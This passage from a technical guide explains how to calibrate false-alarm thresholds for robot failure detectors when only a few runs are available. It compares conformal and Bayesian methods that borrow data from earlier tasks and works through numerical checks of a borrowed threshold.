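Fisch and colleagues tested the method on ten-way image classification, identifying relations between entities in text, and predicting the activity of molecules. Each new task had 16 examples per class for images and text, and 16 in total for molecules. The table gives the average number of classes a method couldn't rule out for images and text, and the average width of the predicted interval for molecules. Smaller is better for both. The method that calibrates only on the new task's examples still uses earlier tasks to learn its score.

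| Test | Target error rate | Calibrated on the new task only | Calibrated on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5% | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| Images | 10% | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Text | 5% | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| Text | 10% | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| Chemistry | 5% | infinite | 3.44 |
| Chemistry | 10% | 3.28 | 2.62 |
| Chemistry | 30% | 1.59 | 1.56 |

Sixteen examples alone can't support a 5 percent target, because the lowest they can support is 1/17, or 5.9 percent. Borrowing data from earlier tasks helps most at the 5 percent target. At a 30 percent target, it makes almost no difference in chemistry, but it shrinks the average answer by 29 percent for images and 15 percent for text. The error rates met their targets in every row.

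The method of Fisch and colleagues met its targets on average over tasks, which is all it guarantees. An average false-alarm rate of 10 percent could mean 5 percent on nine tasks out of ten and 55 percent on the tenth. Fisch and colleagues also offer a version whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence, but that confidence accounts only for sampling noise in the earlier tasks' data, not for the chance that the new task is unusual.

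The small number of earlier tasks is a serious obstacle in robotics. The six real tasks in *VLA-FAIL* would be too few for a target below 14 percent, and the four on the surgical robot would be too few for one below 20 percent.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adds observations from the new group to the calibration set. Because the new group is incomplete while the earlier ones are finished, the method picks an earlier group at random, drops it from the calibration set and treats the new group as having the same size. Half of the new observations help to centre the scores on the new group, and the rest are used for calibration. The observations still missing count as infinitely high scores.

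In simulations with 20 earlier groups of 21 observations and a 5 percent target, this method gave a finite answer only once the new group had 14 observations. The ordinary rank rule needs 19. The 420 earlier observations therefore reduced the number of new observations needed by only five, partly because half of the earlier groups were used to train a predictor. A user with a finished detector wouldn't need to do that.

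At a target error rate of 10 percent, the average interval was 33.5 wide with no new observations, 27.5 with five and 13.6 with 20. When Mallick and colleagues skipped the centring step, the widths were 32.2 with five and 26.7 with 20, so most of the gain came from estimating the new group's centre. The gain was larger in census data, where they used 20 other districts to predict immigrants' incomes in a California district. Five local observations narrowed the average interval from about $531,000 to $316,000. The error rate was 3 percent, so even the narrower intervals were wider than necessary.

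The guarantee requires that a group's size be unrelated to its scores. Robot data can easily break this condition. If a user makes 50 attempts at every task, the hard tasks yield fewer successes and probably higher scores. Choosing a number of successes in advance and keeping that many from every task avoids the problem.

All these methods also fail if the new task isn't a typical member of the population, most likely because the developers trained the detector on the earlier tasks but not on the new one. In the experiments of Podolinsky and colleagues, ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target on unseen tasks at most 21 percent of the time. The earlier tasks should therefore be ones the detector never trained on, and the policy should have had as much training on them as on the new task.

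### Borrowing without giving up the guarantee for each task

Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022), in *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, object to guarantees that average over tasks. They use earlier tasks only to choose a good starting point for the model that computes the scores, then calibrate on the new task's examples alone, leaving each one out in turn. The error rate on that task, averaged over its possible calibration sets, is at most α.

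Park, Cohen and Simeone tested this with nine examples per task and a 10 percent target. On artificial data with five classes, using 100 earlier tasks reduced the average size of the answer from more than four classes to three. On radio signals, where each task was to tell two types of modulation apart, calibration without earlier tasks nearly always returned both types. The method that guarantees only an average over tasks gave smaller answers but missed the target on some individual tasks. Their method also gave smaller answers, and it met the target. On the artificial data, earlier tasks helped with up to about 40 examples per task, but ignoring them was better from about 80 on.

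Data from earlier tasks can't provide a 5 percent threshold from five runs, because the guarantee still requires a target of at least 1/(n+1), or about 17 percent. Subtracting a mean or dividing by a spread estimated from earlier tasks doesn't lower this minimum, since neither changes the order of the peaks. Earlier tasks can make a 17 percent threshold more useful by making the detector better at separating failures from successes.

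*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) similarly computes scores from a Bayesian model, which may share information between groups, and then applies a conformal correction. If the model is wrong, the answers are less precise but the guarantee still holds.

### Bayesian thresholds and assumed tails

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the user believes before seeing the new rollouts, and updates it with data from those rollouts. Data from earlier tasks is a natural source for the prior.

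*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) gives a Bayesian version of conformal prediction, but it doesn't use data from earlier tasks. It starts from the fact that n scores cut the distribution into n+1 slices, and that every way of dividing the probability among the slices is equally likely. It then takes the worst case over all priors. For false alarms, this again gives the Beta law and the exact binomial rank rule. With five runs and the threshold at the highest peak, the user can be 90 percent confident only that the false-alarm rate is below 36.9 percent.

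Snell and Griffiths' approach helps more when the loss can take many values, such as the share of objects missed in an image. In a simulation with ten calibration samples and a 40 percent limit on the average loss, the usual conformal method exceeded the limit in 20.9 percent of 10,000 trials. Their method, set to 95 percent confidence, exceeded it in 0.11 percent. That is well below the 5 percent allowed because the method's guarantee holds for every possible prior. They suggest using specific priors as future work.

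A narrow prior on the new task's mean score can reduce the number of runs needed, but it can also cause too many false alarms on an unusual task. Suppose the means of earlier tasks vary around a common centre with a standard deviation of 0.3σ. The best estimate of the new task's mean then gives the five runs a weight of 31 percent and the common centre 69 percent. The 5 percent threshold is 1.70σ above that estimate, compared with 1.80σ above the mean of the five runs if they are used alone. The false-alarm rate averages 5 percent over tasks from this population, but it averages 16 percent on a task whose mean is σ above the centre. The threshold from the five runs alone would still average 5 percent on that task. If the task means vary by σ, the prior lowers the margin only to 1.78σ. Most of the saving from earlier tasks comes from knowing σ, the spread of scores within a task.

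An assumed tail shape can also be wrong. The table shows what happens when the user has the exact mean and standard deviation but sets the threshold as if the peaks were normally distributed.

| Actual distribution of peaks | Rate at 5% target | Rate at 1% target | Rate at 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Uniform (no tail) | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Laplace (heavy tails on both sides) | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
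| Exponential (long upper tail) | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The errors are modest at a false-alarm target of 5 percent, but at 0.1 percent the exponential peaks produce 17 times the intended number of false alarms. Strict targets depend most on the assumed tail being right, though they also seem to gain most from it because they need the most runs.

A new kind of event can cause a larger error than a slightly wrong curve. Suppose earlier tasks had no recoveries, but in one good run out of ten on the new task the robot drops the cup, picks it up again and finishes, which adds 3σ to the peak. Five runs will contain no recovery 59 percent of the time. The corrected threshold will then interrupt about 13 percent of good runs, and the user could not tell this from those five runs.

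### What a borrowed threshold can't repair

Data from earlier tasks can correct a threshold, but not a detector that no longer separates failures from successes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measures this separation on recorded real-robot runs of four VLAs, as the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. That chance was 62 percent on the task a detector was fitted to and 53.6 percent after a switch of task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If both kinds of run had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 11 percent of failures before the switch and 6 or 7 percent after it. The paper proposes training the detector further as episodes come in, and the updated detector ranked failures better than the frozen one for all four VLAs.

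The data for a proper robot test of borrowing data from earlier tasks may already exist. Podolinsky and colleagues used 228 simulated tasks and released 3,180 labelled episodes, about 14 per task including failures. Even with half the tasks held out, enough remain for a 5 percent target. A researcher could pick five successes from each held-out task, set the threshold using them and the other tasks, and count false alarms on the held-out task's remaining successes.

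### When borrowing is worth it

With a 10 percent false-alarm target, borrowing data from earlier tasks cuts the number of successful rollouts needed from nine to five. At the usual success rates, that saves 7 to 13 attempts, or 10 to 20 minutes, which is too little to justify an assumption that might be wrong. With a 5 percent target, it saves 14 successes, or 35 to 70 minutes. Borrowing helps most when each attempt is expensive, or when the user wants 90 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, which takes 45 successes under the rank rule.

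Even then, the user should first test the method on the earlier tasks by estimating each task's spread from the other tasks, setting its threshold from five of its runs, and measuring the false-alarm rate on its remaining runs. The worst tasks matter more than the average. If none of 20 earlier tasks has a false-alarm rate above 15 percent, the user can be 90 percent confident that at most 10.9 percent of tasks from the same population exceed that rate, provided that each task has enough runs to measure its rate well. If several tasks have rates far above the target, borrowing the spread from other tasks isn't safe.

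The next check uses held-out runs on the new task. Counting alarms, as for an old threshold, is a weak test here. If the true spread is 1.5σ and the false-alarm rate is therefore 13.6 percent, ten held-out runs produce the three alarms needed to reject the threshold only 14 percent of the time. The borrowed model also predicts how high the peaks should be, and this gives two better tests:

- Compare the standard deviation of the ten peaks with σ. If the model is right, it exceeds 1.37σ only 5 percent of the time. If the true spread is 1.5σ, it does so 58 percent of the time, and if it is 2σ, 90 percent.
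- Look for a single peak that is far too high. If the model is right, the chance that any of the ten lies more than 2.82σ above M is at most 5 percent. In the example with the dropped cup, this test catches the problem about 45 percent of the time.

If the model passes, the user can estimate the mean M from all 15 runs. A threshold of M + 1.70σ gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on average, and M + 1.98σ gives 90 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent. A user who needs only the average might as well do four more runs and use the rank rule, which doesn't need the model's assumptions. In the meantime, the borrowed threshold is still useful if a person is nearby and the alarm doesn't yet stop the robot.

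If the model fails, the held-out runs can still help set the threshold. In the invented example, the first five runs and σ = 0.10 gave a threshold of 0.51, and the other four runs peaked at 0.62, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.41. With four held-out runs, the limit for a single peak is M + 2.46σ, or 0.58. The run at 0.62 exceeds this limit, so the user should drop the borrowed spread and apply the rank rule to all nine runs, which gives a threshold of 0.62 at a 10 percent target.
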